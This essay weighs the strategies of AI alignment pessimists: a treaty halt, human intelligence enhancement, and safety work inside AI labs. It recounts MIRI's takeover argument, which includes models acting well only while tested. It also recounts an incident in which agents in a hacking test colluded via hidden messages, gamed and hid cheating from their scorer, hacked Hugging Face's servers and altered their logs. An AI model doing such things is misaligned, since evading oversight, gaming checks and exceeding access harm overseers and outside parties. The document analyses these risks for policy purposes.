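# Halt advocacy, human enhancement or work inside AI companies: how alignment pessimists choose

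## Who the alignment pessimists are and what they choose between

Alignment is the task of making an AI system reliably pursue what its makers, or humanity, intend. It matters most for superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly every mental task. If a superintelligence pursued something else, people might be unable to correct it or switch it off. Takeover risk is the probability that AI systems permanently take control from humans. Many people who fear a takeover expect it to kill everyone, though it could leave survivors.

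Alignment pessimists think that, on the present course, researchers will probably not solve alignment for superintelligence in time. Most of them do not think the problem is unsolvable, and many want superintelligence eventually. They object that a few companies are racing towards it faster than anyone is learning to control it. Estimates of the danger vary widely, sometimes even from the same person. Geoffrey Hinton, among the most cited scientists in the field, has called a 10% chance of human extinction within twenty years a reasonable number, and has also put the existential threat at more than 50%. Many pessimists also doubt that governments will agree to the obvious remedy, stopping the race, which makes it hard to decide what to work on.

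### Why they expect failure

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a small nonprofit in Berkeley, California, has made the case at greatest length, notably in *The Problem* (2024). MIRI argues that computers that learn to do a task rarely stop at the human level. Go programs, for example, went in about a year from never beating the weakest professionals to never losing to the strongest. An AI that can do AI research can also help to build its successor, so the gap between roughly human and far superhuman systems may be short. Such systems would very likely pursue goals, because finishing a long, hard task requires working towards an outcome despite obstacles. Engineers train a network until its behaviour scores well rather than writing in its goals, and many different goals can produce the same good behaviour in training but different behaviour outside it. Testing catches less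 of this than one would hope, since a system clever enough to recognise a test has a reason to behave well until the tests stop mattering. Nearly any goal is also easier to reach with more resources and no interference, which would bring a powerful AI with the wrong goal into conflict with people. MIRI concludes that with anything like today's methods, "the expected outcome is human extinction".

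The history of Go and similar tasks supports this argument's claim about speed, at least where a computer can score the results. But its claims about what a superintelligence would want are inferences, because nobody has one to examine.

Others accept much of the argument but still think ordinary safety work has a real chance. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the grant-maker Open Philanthropy and is married to Anthropic's president, set out such a view in 2023. He argued that you need a plan when doing nothing means near-certain failure, and he did not think AI was such a case. He preferred a "playbook" of four kinds of work: alignment research, standards and monitoring, a careful AI company that stays competitive, and information security. Some success at any of them helps a little, even if the others go badly. He thought the odds of avoiding AI takeover were "nontrivial" even if the safety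 field never grew, but added that nontrivial was obviously not good enough.

Karnofsky and MIRI disagree about the first AI systems of roughly human ability. Karnofsky thought that aligning them could turn out to be trivial or extremely hard. If someone succeeded, the systems could then do huge amounts of alignment research before anything much smarter arrived. He granted that AI might surpass its supervisors too quickly for this, but saw no reason to think that was more than 50% likely. Pessimists of MIRI's kind expect too little time between human-level systems and much smarter ones, and they doubt that humans could check the systems' research. A modest improvement in a company's practices could therefore prevent disaster if Karnofsky is right, but if MIRI is right, disaster would most likely happen anyway.

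### MIRI's change of strategy

MIRI had changed direction before. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Brian and Sabine Atkins founded it in 2000 to bring about smarter-than-human AI as fast as possible, assuming that greater intelligence brings greater morality. Yudkowsky later rejected that assumption, and around 2003 MIRI turned to alignment. It spent some years building a community around the problem, then moved to mathematical theory in 2013 and to more engineering-heavy research in 2017. In December 2020 Nate Soares, who then ran MIRI, wrote that the 2017 effort had "largely failed". MIRI spent much of the next two years looking for a better plan.

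In 2023 MIRI decided to put policy and communications ahead of research and to seek an international agreement to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI. Malo Bourgon, its new chief executive, explained the decision in a strategy update at the start of 2024. He wrote that MIRI had lost hope that anyone would find a technical solution in time, partly because GPT-4 and its immediate predecessor were more impressive than some of its staff had expected. In a poll in autumn 2023, the median estimate among its researchers was nine years until artificial general intelligence.

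The other reason was that the public had listened, which MIRI had not expected. In a March 2023 *TIME* article, Yudkowsky called for an indefinite worldwide moratorium on large training runs, the long computations that produce new AI models. According to MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024), the article was the most viewed page on the magazine's website for a week and prompted worried questions at a White House briefing. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind then signed a one-sentence statement that ranked extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. At a Senate forum on AI that Bourgon attended, the majority leader began by asking the guests for their probability of doom.

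Bourgon wrote that MIRI's new plan, policy work, seemed "very unlikely to save us", but that every other plan MIRI knew of seemed even less likely to. The rest of the pessimists' debate is largely about how to rank these plans.

In May 2024, MIRI (2024) said more bluntly that the objective was to persuade the major powers to shut down frontier AI development, meaning work on the most capable models. As a lesser request, it asked governments and companies to prepare an "off-switch", the legal and technical means to stop later if they decided they must. MIRI would not soften its language because, it argued, plenty of other groups already took a diplomatic approach, and only the full message could move politicians to measures this large. It added that many people in those groups privately agreed with it. MIRI accepted that some politicians might discount its views or stop inviting it for a while.

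MIRI has kept to this course since. Yudkowsky and Soares published a bestselling book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, in September 2025. A few months earlier, Barnett and Scher (2025), two members of MIRI's governance team, compared four paths the world might take in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, including light regulation and a standoff in which countries sabotage each other's projects. They judged that only an off-switch followed by a halt avoided an unacceptable risk of catastrophe. MIRI had been asking for a halt since 2023, so the paper is more useful as an account of MIRI's reasoning than as independent support for a halt.

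Not everybody at MIRI agreed with the change. In a note to the 2024 update, Lisa Thiergart, then on the staff, wrote that research was MIRI's real advantage, and that over the next one to three years she expected more from influencing decision makers at the AI companies than from regulation. A reader objected that, by this reader's count, only ten to twenty people had ever formed original approaches to alignment, many from similar starting assumptions, so their failure was weak evidence that the problem would resist another decade of work. That is a fair reason not to read too much into MIRI's own record, but it is a weaker answer to the worry about time. MIRI now says it would be uncomfortable ruling out AI more capable than any human within a year or two, so the decade may not be available.

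### The three routes

These campaigners use "halt" to mean an enforced international stop, lasting years or decades, to the development of more capable general AI. MIRI is the best-known advocate of a halt. Its staff have drafted a treaty that would leave today's safe applications in use (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*). MIRI as an organisation does not take part in street protests. PauseAI organises demonstrations, and ControlAI lobbies legislators.

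Human intelligence enhancement means using biology or technology to make people much smarter, in the hope that they could solve alignment where today's researchers cannot. Yudkowsky and Soares both favour it, and think humanity should leave alignment to enhanced successors rather than attempt it at its current level of ability. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, a former MIRI researcher, is the most persistent advocate of the genetic version, which would make future children smarter through their genes.

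Inside-lab work is safety research or internal persuasion by employees of the companies that build frontier AI. Its supporters reason that if nobody stops these companies, a good deal will depend on who works there and what they have prepared. Buck Shlegeris, who heads the nonprofit Redwood Research, has argued for planning for a company where perhaps ten people take the danger seriously and have little power.

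A pessimist can support more than one of these options. Yudkowsky and Soares, for example, want a halt first, to allow time for human enhancement. But people still have to choose where to spend their careers and donations. Working inside an AI company can also conflict with seeking a halt, because a safety researcher there may be helping the company go faster or look more responsible than it is.

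### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents at OpenAI broke out of a test and attacked another company. An agent is an AI model that uses software tools to work through a task on its own. Pessimists and their critics have cited the episode in their arguments ever since.

OpenAI was testing how well its models could break into software, using GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased research prototype with some of the safeguards on its public products removed. According to *'Warning shots' for AI*, an account by the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, roughly a third of the tasks were accidentally impossible, and training had taught the agents to keep trying regardless. OpenAI meant each agent to work alone, but about 1,200 found a way to leave one another messages and exchanged more than 70,000. Within four hours they had a method of cheating that would have worked on every task. They spent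 most of the next five days on ways to hide the cheating from the automatic scorer, which led them onto the internet and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. About 700 agents joined that attack. They ran code on dozens of servers and took full control of one, but did no major damage to Hugging Face or its customers.

In July, OpenAI (2026) gave the first public explanation of the motive, mistakenly saying that its models had gone after the test's solutions. In August, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research published an independent investigation. They found that the agents could already produce the answers and broke in mainly to learn how the scorer worked so they could fool it (reported in Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). The agents also tampered with the logs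 of their own actions. The correction makes the episode worse, because sustained concealment is closer to what pessimists fear than stealing answers.

OpenAI noticed none of this for about a week. Hugging Face shut out the last of the agents on 13 July and announced the intrusion on the 16th. The next day OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether its own data was affected. It identified the culprit only after 19 July, when other agents set off an alarm by breaking into one of OpenAI's computing clusters. OpenAI had no legal duty to tell anyone. Booth (2026) explains in *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* that the new disclosure laws in California and New York cover only incidents that risk more than fifty deaths or serious injuries, or over a billion dollars of damage.

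For pessimists, the agents behaved much as the theory predicts. Training gave them an aim that nobody intended, and they worked together and covered their tracks to pursue it. Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien (2026) stress that they also acquired resources and chose leaders. A more hopeful reader can reply that the agents were mostly trying to get a passing grade, that Hugging Face stopped them, and that OpenAI has since tightened its monitoring, which is how ordinary safety work is supposed to proceed. But an OpenAI employee told Booth that similar incidents "have been happening for a while" inside the company and that it could not patch every hole. The episode is strong evidence that OpenAI could not reliably contain or monitor the models it already had. It is much weaker evidence about whether a superintelligence would seize control, and it does not settle the disagreement between Karnofsky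 and MIRI, since both would have expected some early failures.

Its political effects came faster. According to 80,000 Hours, within a week of OpenAI's disclosure 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to build the tools for deliberately pacing AI development. In late August, OpenAI said its largest planned training run was on hold. In September, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a bill to ban superintelligence, and a YouGov poll found that half of Americans were concerned that AI would end the human race.

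The pessimists remain divided despite greater attention. In the autumn the blogger Scott Alexander criticised campaigners who mainly urge AI companies and their staff to "stop unilaterally and raise awareness", though he still supports a global pause. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, replied that anyone helping to build something that might kill everyone needs a very good reason to continue. He also acknowledged that the practical differences between his position and Alexander's were smaller than they first appeared.

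## How to choose when every option will probably fail

MIRI chose the plan it thought most likely to work, though it expected even that one to fail. Someone deciding where to spend a career or a donation needs a slightly different comparison, based on each option's marginal effect, which is how much one more person or dollar would change the chance of a good outcome. This effect can be large for an option that will probably fail and almost zero for one with good prospects.

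### Ranking by marginal effect

The reasoning comes from expected utility theory, which is the prevailing theory of how to choose means to an end, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022). For each option, you multiply the value of each possible outcome by its probability and add up the results, then pick the option with the largest total. Someone who cares only about whether humanity survives has two outcomes to consider, so the best option is the one that makes survival most likely.

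An example with invented numbers shows how this can favour the less promising option. Suppose humanity has two independent routes to survival and needs only one to work. The crowded route has a 30% chance of success and the neglected route 5%. Humanity's overall chance is then 33.5%, or one minus the chance that both fail (0.70 × 0.95). Now suppose 100 more people become available.

| | Crowded route | Neglected route |
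|---|---|---|
| People working on it now | 3,000 | 50 |
| Chance of success now | 30% | 5% |
| Chance of success with 100 more people | 30.1% | 6% |
| Humanity's overall chance if the 100 go here | 33.6% | 34.2% |

The newcomers add 0.7 percentage points to humanity's chance if they join the neglected route and about 0.1 if they join the crowded one, even though the crowded route is six times as likely to succeed.

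This works only because the neglected route responds much more strongly to effort. A low chance of success is no reason to expect that and, if anything, counts against it. If some effort raised both routes' odds (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure) by the same small proportion, the 30% route would gain more than four times as many percentage points as the 5% route. Neglect can outweigh this, since 100 people triple the smaller field but enlarge the bigger one by about 3%. In an *FAQ* (2026) on whether genetic enhancement can arrive in time, Benson-Tilsen asks whether you would rather be the 3,000th person working on AI safety, the 300th working on AI regulation or the 3rd working on speeding up human intelligence enhancement. The question is fair, but neglect helps only where effort can shift the obstacle, and sometimes nobody works on a route because it is a dead end.

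A route may also succeed without ensuring survival. A halt, for instance, might only delay the danger. If humanity would survive with 60% probability after a halt and 20% without one, raising the chance of a halt by one percentage point raises the chance of survival by only 0.4 points.

MIRI has called persuading governments to shut down frontier AI "the most viable path". This assessment of the path's prospects is useful to a possible donor, but the donor also needs to know whether more money would make more difference there than elsewhere.

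### Playing to outs

*Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs* (Ladish, 2022) applies to AI a rule that players of the card game Magic: The Gathering use when they are losing. An out is a way to still win the game, such as drawing the one card that would turn it around. A player who is far behind should work out which cards could still win and prepare to draw one of them, even if it probably won't come. Limiting the damage and taking small gains is tempting, but it nearly always just delays defeat.

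This follows from the expected-value rule. Cases where the player loses whatever they do don't affect the comparison between options, because the choice makes no difference in them. The player should therefore choose based on the cases where the choice matters.

Ladish expected any successful plan for AI to need several things to go right, and thought it legitimate to work on one even if the others looked unlikely to happen in time. For example, someone might reasonably study how to verify a treaty while doubting that anyone will sign one. Benson-Tilsen applies the same rule to enhancement. The *FAQ* argues that outs are scarce, that making people much smarter is one of them, and that humanity would waste a pause in AI if nobody used it to work on a lasting solution.

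The analogy is limited because a Magic player knows what is in the deck. Several readers of Ladish's essay objected that in real life you never know all your outs, and that chasing one may ruin others you hadn't noticed. One added that if your outs include "things turn out less bad than I think", ordinary sensible play usually beats a desperate gamble. Ladish mostly accepted this, and replied that people with no known outs should start by looking for some. Ladish also worried more about people who had stopped looking for good plans than about people with dangerous ones.

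Yudkowsky had given a sterner warning in the post to which Ladish was replying. He wrote that people facing bad odds tend to assume an unpleasant fact is false, on the grounds that everyone is doomed anyway if it is true. They usually do this more than once, and someone who makes four such assumptions, each with a 20% chance of being true, is planning for a world that has less than a 0.2% chance of being the real one. Plans that start this way also tend to do harm, because their inventors dismiss objections with the same argument.

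Playing to an out and making a convenient assumption can look alike, since both involve preparing for something improbable. The difference is that playing to an out also takes account of what happens if the improbable thing doesn't occur. For example, a campaigner might think there is a 5% chance that a government is about to back a halt. A dramatic stunt would raise humanity's chance of survival by ten percentage points if the government is ready, but would otherwise lower it by one point by discrediting the cause. A campaigner who simply assumes the government is ready expects a gain of ten points, but weighing both cases gives an expected loss of almost half a point (0.05 × 10 − 0.95 × 1 = −0.45). Drafting a treaty for the same government might help just as much if it is ready and do almost no harm if it isn't, so that would be a real attempt to play to an out.

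### Death with dignity and log-odds

Yudkowsky published his post on April Fools' Day 2022, with a title announcing "Death with Dignity" as MIRI's new strategy. He wrote that humanity would not solve alignment or even try very hard, and that since survival was out of reach, people should aim to help humanity die with a little more dignity. The title was a joke, but Ladish pointed out that Yudkowsky was saying much the same at other times.

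Despite the name, he was not telling people to give up. He defined dignity as the log-odds of humanity's survival, so that anything which improves those odds counts as dignified. If p is the probability of survival, the odds are p/(1 − p), and the log-odds are the logarithm of that. With logarithms to base 2 the unit is the bit, and doubling the odds always adds exactly one bit. The same gain of one percentage point is then worth very different amounts at different starting points:

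| Change in the probability of survival | Change in the odds | Gain in bits |
|---|---|---|
| 1% to 2% | 0.0101 to 0.0204 | 1.01 |
| 10% to 11% | 0.111 to 0.124 | 0.15 |
| 50% to 51% | 1.00 to 1.04 | 0.06 |

Measured in log-odds, raising humanity's chance of survival from 1% to 2% counts about 18 times as much as raising it from 50% to 51%, although each saves humanity in one more case out of a hundred.

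Yudkowsky's purpose in redefining the goal was largely psychological. A person who thinks survival has almost no chance finds it hard to keep working, because even their best work would leave the chance near zero. *MIRI's Death with Dignity, but in 80 seconds* describes three ways out: change your psychology, which is hard; change your beliefs, which amounts to hoping against the evidence; or change your goal. Yudkowsky chose the third, replacing "humanity survives", which a person will probably fail to achieve, with "I improved the log-odds", which they can achieve by degrees. He also hoped the new goal would guard against wishful thinking, since people who are not relying on success have less reason to fool themselves about it.

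A pessimist will make the same choice whether counting in bits or in percentage points, if each option is certain to change a single overall probability of survival by a known amount. Log-odds always rise when probability rises, so from any given starting point the option that reaches the highest probability also reaches the highest log-odds. From 1%, for example, an option that leads to 2% beats one that leads to 1.5% on either measure, gaining 1.01 bits rather than 0.59, or 1 percentage point rather than 0.5.

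The measures can disagree when a donor uses log-odds to score each route separately. Raising one route from 1% to 2% adds a full bit, while raising another from 30% to 35% adds only a third of a bit, yet the second donation probably does about five times as much for survival. The measures can also disagree about gambles. Compare a sure 4% chance of survival with a coin toss that leads to either 1% or 9%. The coin toss is better for humanity because it gives a 5% chance on average, but its average log-odds are lower, equivalent to a sure chance of only about 3%. Anyone who wants humanity to survive should therefore choose by averaging the probabilities and use bits only to keep up morale.

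When pessimists average probabilities across views, most of the expected benefit of their work can come from a view they think is probably wrong. Take someone who is 90% confident that humanity's chance is 1%, but gives a 10% probability to a more hopeful view on which it is 50%. Suppose a piece of work would improve humanity's odds by a tenth of a bit in either case. It adds about 1.7 percentage points if the hopeful view is right and less than 0.1 if the gloomy view is right, so nearly three quarters of its expected benefit depends on the hopeful view. This doesn't justify assuming that the hopeful view is true, because any harm the work would do if the gloomy view is right still counts at 90% weight. But a follower of MIRI who gives some credence to Karnofsky's picture of the problem should give the work Karnofsky favours more attention than that credence alone would suggest, provided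 it adds about as many bits as other work for the same effort.

Ladish thought the strategy behind "dying with dignity" was sound but the slogan was bad. Most people take the phrase to mean a terminally ill patient accepting death, and Ladish reported that a leading alignment researcher had lost motivation from hearing that every plan would fail. That is one anecdote, and some other readers found Yudkowsky's version bracing. Both writers rejected reckless behaviour. Yudkowsky argued that lying to gain support would destroy the trust people need to coordinate if a real chance appears, and Ladish argued that violent plans are mostly stupid and unlikely to work.

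### Planning for the early dates

Pessimists also have to decide which date to plan for. Many people use the median forecast, the year by which they think artificial general intelligence (AGI) is as likely as not to have arrived. Colbourn (2026), writing in January, argued in *AI Risk timelines* that the deadline should be the year by which the chance reaches 10%, and that 2026 was that year. If astronomers saw a 10% chance that aliens would land this year, Colbourn wrote, humanity would be doing a lot more than it is about AI. Colbourn wanted a global treaty banning superintelligence in place by the deadline.

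One reader objected that the forecasts behind the 10% estimated when a single system would pass a list of tests, including a school mathematics exam, an old video game and a conversation in which it passes for human, and that a system could pass them all without being dangerous. Colbourn replied that a system so general could also automate AI research and so lead quickly to superintelligence, and added that step to the argument. The objection weakens the case for the particular date more than the principle. The year is now almost over and no AI has taken control, but a 10% risk meant a 90% chance of that outcome.

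The principle is a good rule for precautions. People install smoke alarms even when they don't expect a fire for decades. If the harm is permanent and the protection works only when it is already in place, acting a few years too early does much less damage than acting a few years too late.

It works less well as a rule for choosing projects. Suppose the hazard rate for AGI is 5%, meaning that each year it has a 5% chance of arriving if it has not arrived yet. The cumulative chance passes 10% early in the third year and reaches 50% only in the fourteenth. A project that needs ten years to produce results has a 60% chance of finishing before AGI arrives, so it keeps 60% of the value it would have with no deadline. A person who plans for the median would treat that project as safely in time, and a person who plans for the 10% date would treat it as useless. A project that needs three years keeps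 86% of its value. The ten-year project is still the better choice if its benefit, when it finishes in time, is 50% larger than the three-year project's.

Scenarios in which AGI arrives early may deserve additional weight because fewer people have prepared for them, but there may be little anyone can do about them. Benson-Tilsen's *FAQ* argues that if AGI is coming in five years, there are few ways out unless alignment turns out to be easy. The best option may then be one that works only in a minority of futures, as a reader of Shlegeris's *Ten people on the inside* (2025) observed. Another reader was uneasy about where that remark leads, noting that for years people had put off thinking about an early arrival because it was hard to plan for, and had worked on the 2030s instead. I think that is a reason to look harder for things that could help early, although it doesn't justify early projects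 that wouldn't help.

### Whether the probabilities are too small to act on

Philosophers commonly object that expected value theory can lead to fanaticism. The guest essay *Tiny probabilities of great value* begins with a mild case. Charity A saves one life for certain, and Charity B has a 1% chance of saving 1,000 people. The theory favours Charity B because it saves ten lives in expectation. Under the theory, a 0.1% chance of saving 10,000 people is just as good, and the essay notes that the probability can keep falling as long as the number of lives rises to match.

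*In Defense of Fanaticism* (Wilkinson 2022) states the principle exactly: for any probability ε, however tiny, and any certain benefit v, however large, some prize V is big enough that a chance ε of V is better than v for sure. In its main example, a donor can either save one person from malaria or fund speculative physics with perhaps a 1 in 10^100 chance of bringing infinitely many happy lives into existence. The physics has the higher expected value. *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility* (Monton 2019) concludes that we should treat very small probabilities as zero, whatever is at stake.

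Wilkinson accepts fanaticism because rejecting it also has strange implications. Most people would trade a benefit for a slightly lower chance of a vastly larger one, but someone who keeps making such trades eventually ends up with a tiny chance of an enormous prize. To avoid that, they must refuse at least one trade that looks clearly good. Wilkinson also argues that people who reject fanaticism must sometimes let their choices depend on remote events they cannot affect, such as what happened in ancient Egypt. Wilkinson has since defended this argument against critics in *Egyptology and Fanaticism*.

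The pessimists' choice doesn't depend on how this dispute is resolved. Many of the estimates people give for a halt or for the other routes fall between 1% and 20%, far above the odds in Wilkinson's example. People do sometimes treat a 1% risk as nothing, but Wilkinson considers this an error, and it seems to be one. In one study Wilkinson cites, many respondents thought an operation with a 1% chance of permanent harm was no worse than one with no risk. In another, subjects would pay nothing to insure against a 1% chance of catastrophic loss.

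The objection has more force when applied to one person, whose chance of making the difference is much smaller than the route's chance of success. Greaves, MacAskill and colleagues (2022), in *On the desire to make a difference*, imagine a donor, Evie, whose $1,000 might have one chance in a trillion trillion of preventing human extinction. They point out that extinction itself may be quite likely, even though the chance that her donation makes the difference is tiny. In the invented example above, the 100 newcomers on the neglected route each add about one chance in 14,000. That is somewhat less than an American's yearly risk of dying on the roads, and people buy seat belts to guard against risks of that size. A newcomer can also justify the work without counting trillions of future lives, because one chance in 14,000 of saving the eight billion people now alive is worth more than half a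 million lives in expectation.

A small donor is in a weaker position. If a billion dollars would raise humanity's chance of survival by one percentage point, $1,000 would raise it by one in 100 million, and someone who rounds small probabilities down might well treat that as zero. But if a million such donors did so, together they would give up the full percentage point. In any case, rounding down doesn't help a pessimist choose a route, because it would make a small donation worthless on every route. Comparing the stakes doesn't help either, because survival is at stake on all of them.

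### Wanting to make a difference

Some people accept the arithmetic and still don't want to spend their lives on something that will probably achieve nothing. Greaves told 80,000 Hours that anyone who wants to be sure of making a difference should not work on extinction risk, because humanity either goes extinct early or it doesn't, and the chance that one contribution changes the outcome is minuscule. She distinguished this wish to make a difference from ordinary risk aversion, which is about how well the world might go rather than your own part in it.

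Greaves and colleagues show that the preference can lead people to choose what is worse for the world. In one of their examples a coin decides how good the world will be. The table uses their numbers, with a small bonus of 1 added to option B:

| | Value of the world if heads | Value if tails | Difference the person makes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 10 | 0 | none |
| Option A | 20 | 10 | 10 either way |
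| Option B | 10 | 21 | 0 or 21 |

Someone who dislikes the risk of making no difference can prefer option A, which guarantees that they make a difference of 10, to option B. But the world has an even chance of ending up with a value of 10 or 20 under A, and of 10 or 21 under B. B is at least as likely as A to reach any given level of value and more likely to reach the highest, a relation known as stochastic dominance, so no one who cared only about the world would choose A.

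A group of such people can do worse still. Two people, Rio and Renzo, can each choose between a safe project that saves two lives but does a little harm and a risky one that saves either four lives or none. Exactly one of the risky projects will succeed, though nobody knows which. If both choose the risky project, they are certain to save four lives and do no harm. If each wants to be sure of having helped, both may choose the safe project, which saves the same number of lives but also does harm. Pessimists could easily make the same mistake. If they all take jobs where they can see their own progress, hardly anyone will work on the approaches that will probably fail but could save everyone.

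*Better difference-making views*, a reply to this argument, describes versions of the preference that avoid these problems, for instance by no longer treating inaction as the default against which to measure a person's contribution. Greaves and colleagues themselves do not call the preference immoral, and they accept that a person may want a meaningful life as well as a better world. The preference also has some practical support, because people who see no results often burn out, and they have less marginal effect on a route where they would last two years than on one where they would last ten. The risk of burnout should therefore count in the estimate of a route's marginal effect, but it does not justify demanding certainty of having mattered.

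Odds of 20% don't remove this difficulty, because even if a halt happens, it would probably have happened without any given campaigner. The aversion applies to all three routes, though perhaps least to work inside a company, where a safety researcher can at least point to a system they made somewhat safer.

### How far to trust the estimates

The most damaging objection concerns where the probabilities come from. Rethink Priorities' *An epistemic defense of rounding down* distinguishes low objective chances, such as those of a lottery, from low credences that reflect our ignorance of how the world works. The defence is that we may ignore low credences because we don't know enough to rely on them. An obvious difficulty is that any threshold for ignoring them seems arbitrary.

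Estimates about AI are all credences of this kind. Yudkowsky went further than most, writing that if a plan in a field this unfamiliar seems to have a 40% chance of working, its real chance is about zero. That is surely too harsh as a general rule, and if applied evenly it would also rule out the plans he prefers. But he is right that plans usually turn out worse than expected.

Marginal effects are harder to estimate than the odds of success, and they are barely easier to estimate when those odds are 20% rather than 1%. A forecaster might use past treaties to defend a 5% chance of a halt, but no comparable record shows what the next hundred campaigners would add, and it may be unclear whether they would help or do harm. If a campaign has a 60% chance of helping and a 40% chance of backfiring by the same amount, its expected effect is only a fifth of what it would be if the campaign were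 certain to help.

Rounding all of this down to zero would be a mistake because it would leave pessimists with no way to choose. They can do better by asking how wrong an estimate would have to be to change the ranking. In the invented example, the neglected route came out about seven times better than the crowded one. But the crowded route would be better if the neglected route's 100 newcomers raised its chance of success by a tenth of a percentage point instead of a whole one, and few people could honestly claim to know which figure is right.

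## The case for seeking a halt even at low odds

Alignment research, inside a company or out, prevents disaster only if somebody learns to align superintelligence before anybody builds it. A halt would require governments to stop a few very expensive projects, but it wouldn't require solving alignment first. Someone who has given up on solving alignment in time can therefore still see how a halt could work, even if they expect governments to refuse.

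MIRI reaches this conclusion by ruling out the alternatives. Its April 2026 *Summary* describes four possible paths and explains why MIRI rejects three of them. If the United States raced ahead and won, it would not keep the power it gained, because the AI models would sooner or later take it. Light regulation would not change the companies' methods. Threats of sabotage work only if countries can spot a project before it becomes dangerous. Scher and colleagues add that regulators and international bodies don't know how to align advanced AI any better than the companies do, so putting them in charge would not solve the problem.

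Scher and colleagues think even a 10% chance of extinction is reason enough to seek a halt, since the nuclear industry takes strict precautions against accidents that are hundreds of times less likely and would kill millions of times fewer people. They also expect a halt to reduce mass unemployment and AI misuse, which could win over people who don't worry about an AI takeover.

Halt advocates admit that the political will does not exist, but believe it would if leaders understood the danger. MIRI has drafted a treaty for governments to use if that will emerges, while PauseAI demonstrates and ControlAI lobbies to create it. Opinion has shifted quickly since 2023, and the Hugging Face incident shifted it further. But voters who tell pollsters that AI frightens them have not yet agreed to accept the sacrifices a shutdown would require, and no president has either. In the meantime, governments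 could build the ability to halt AI development before agreeing that they will need it.

A reader of MIRI's 2024 communications strategy pointed out that a cap on the size of training runs would not even double the time available, because researchers would keep finding better algorithms, and asked where the hope lay. A MIRI staff member called the policy proposals "an incredible longshot" and said that MIRI mostly expected everyone to die. MIRI took the reader's objection seriously in the treaty it drafted the following year.

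### What MIRI's draft agreement would do

Scher and colleagues published the draft in November 2025 with a commentary on each article. They call its numbers best guesses and expect governments to split its contents among several treaties.

The United States and China would lead the coalition and form its Executive Council, which could take new measures only if both agreed. Other powers might join the council later. A technical body under the council would run the inspections and keep the rules up to date. In an emergency, its director could immediately change the limits for thirty days, subject to a veto by either country.

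The central rule limits the computation that goes into training an AI model, counted in basic arithmetic operations:

| Operations in the training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Below 10²² | No oversight |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ | American and Chinese inspectors at the site must both approve the run in writing, and it may use only methods on an approved list |
| Above 10²⁴ | Banned, unless the technical body makes an exception, for example for self-driving cars or medicine |

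The ceiling is deliberately low, below the roughly 3 × 10²⁴ operations it took to train DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that was near the state of the art in August 2025. People could keep using existing models but could not give them more than 10²³ operations of further training. Scher and colleagues would rather limit what an AI can do, but they limit training computation because nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it.

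To enforce the limits, governments would have to know where the chips are. Within 120 days, each country would bring every group of chips more powerful than sixteen H100s into sites open to inspection. The H100 is a common AI chip made by Nvidia, and sixteen of them cost about $500,000 in 2025. Large data centres could stay where they are, under their current owners. Owners of smaller clusters might have to move their chips to an approved site and use them remotely.

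The number sixteen is based on how much computing a cluster of that size can do. Sixteen H100s running at half their top speed perform about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ operations a second, so they reach 10²² operations in a week but need two years to reach 10²⁴. A hobbyist would therefore be unlikely to break the rules by accident, and someone trying to cheat with one unmonitored cluster would need a long time.

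At the approved sites, inspectors would use cameras, measure electricity use and rerun some of the declared work to check that the owners had described it truthfully. They could also require slow cables between chips, because training needs much faster connections than running a finished model. If inspectors couldn't tell what the chips were doing, the owners would have to switch the chips off. Inspectors would track new chips from the factory, which is practical because one company, TSMC, makes about 90% of the most advanced ones.

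All of this would soon fail if research continued. The computation needed to reach a given level of ability has been falling by a factor of about three each year. At that rate, in a little over four years, 10²² operations would achieve what 10²⁴ achieve now, and an unmonitored cluster could do in a week what would take it two years today. The draft therefore bans research that makes general AI more capable or cheaper to train, and research into better AI chips. Publishing or teaching the banned work would also be illegal. Applied research, such as work on medical diagnosis, could continue. To check compliance, officials would interview former AI researchers, track where they work and place auditors in some organisations. Scher and colleagues think this is manageable because the leading companies employ only about 5,000 researchers. They concede that a handful of people pursuing a different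 approach on ordinary computers would be much harder to find.

The draft relies mostly on national intelligence agencies and whistleblowers to catch cheats, and whistleblowers would get legal protection and asylum. The council could also demand access to a suspected site within 24 hours, up to twenty times a year in each country. Members would normally answer a violation with sanctions. As a last resort, any member could sabotage a project, seize its chips or bomb its data centre, even in a country that never signed. The other members promise not to retaliate. The commentary cites the Israeli and American air strikes on Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025 as a precedent.

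According to the commentary, precedents show only that governments can agree to such measures, which may still fail. The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty is generally considered a success, yet four countries have acquired nuclear weapons outside it, and MIRI believes that even one superintelligence would be too many. The draft is also weak where it matters most, because a surprise inspection needs the consent of the whole council, so the United States and China could each block an inspection of its own sites. The two would continue to spy on each other, but neither could bomb the other's data centres without risking a nuclear war.

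Delay also weakens the plan. In August 2025, Scher and colleagues thought existing models could not contribute much to building a superintelligence, so inspectors would mainly need to distinguish training a model from running one. Models have improved a great deal since then. If they can now do much of the research themselves, inspectors would also have to monitor what people use them for, and the commentary warns that this monitoring could become impossible.

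### Plan S and Plan A

The most detailed alternative is Plan A, which the forecasting group AI Futures Project recommends in *AI 2040*, a scenario from July 2026. Under the plan, the United States and China agree to postpone superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. After a pause of roughly a year, they let companies build steadily more capable systems. AI reaches the level of the best human experts in about five years, and superintelligence follows about five years later, once researchers are very confident that they can align it.

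Plan A and MIRI's draft both start with the chips. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* reports an estimate that the two governments could trace 98.5% of existing chips. But under Plan A, companies keep building data centres, and most progress comes from these rather than from new algorithms. Researchers must publish their algorithms, and an international consortium decides which are too dangerous to use.

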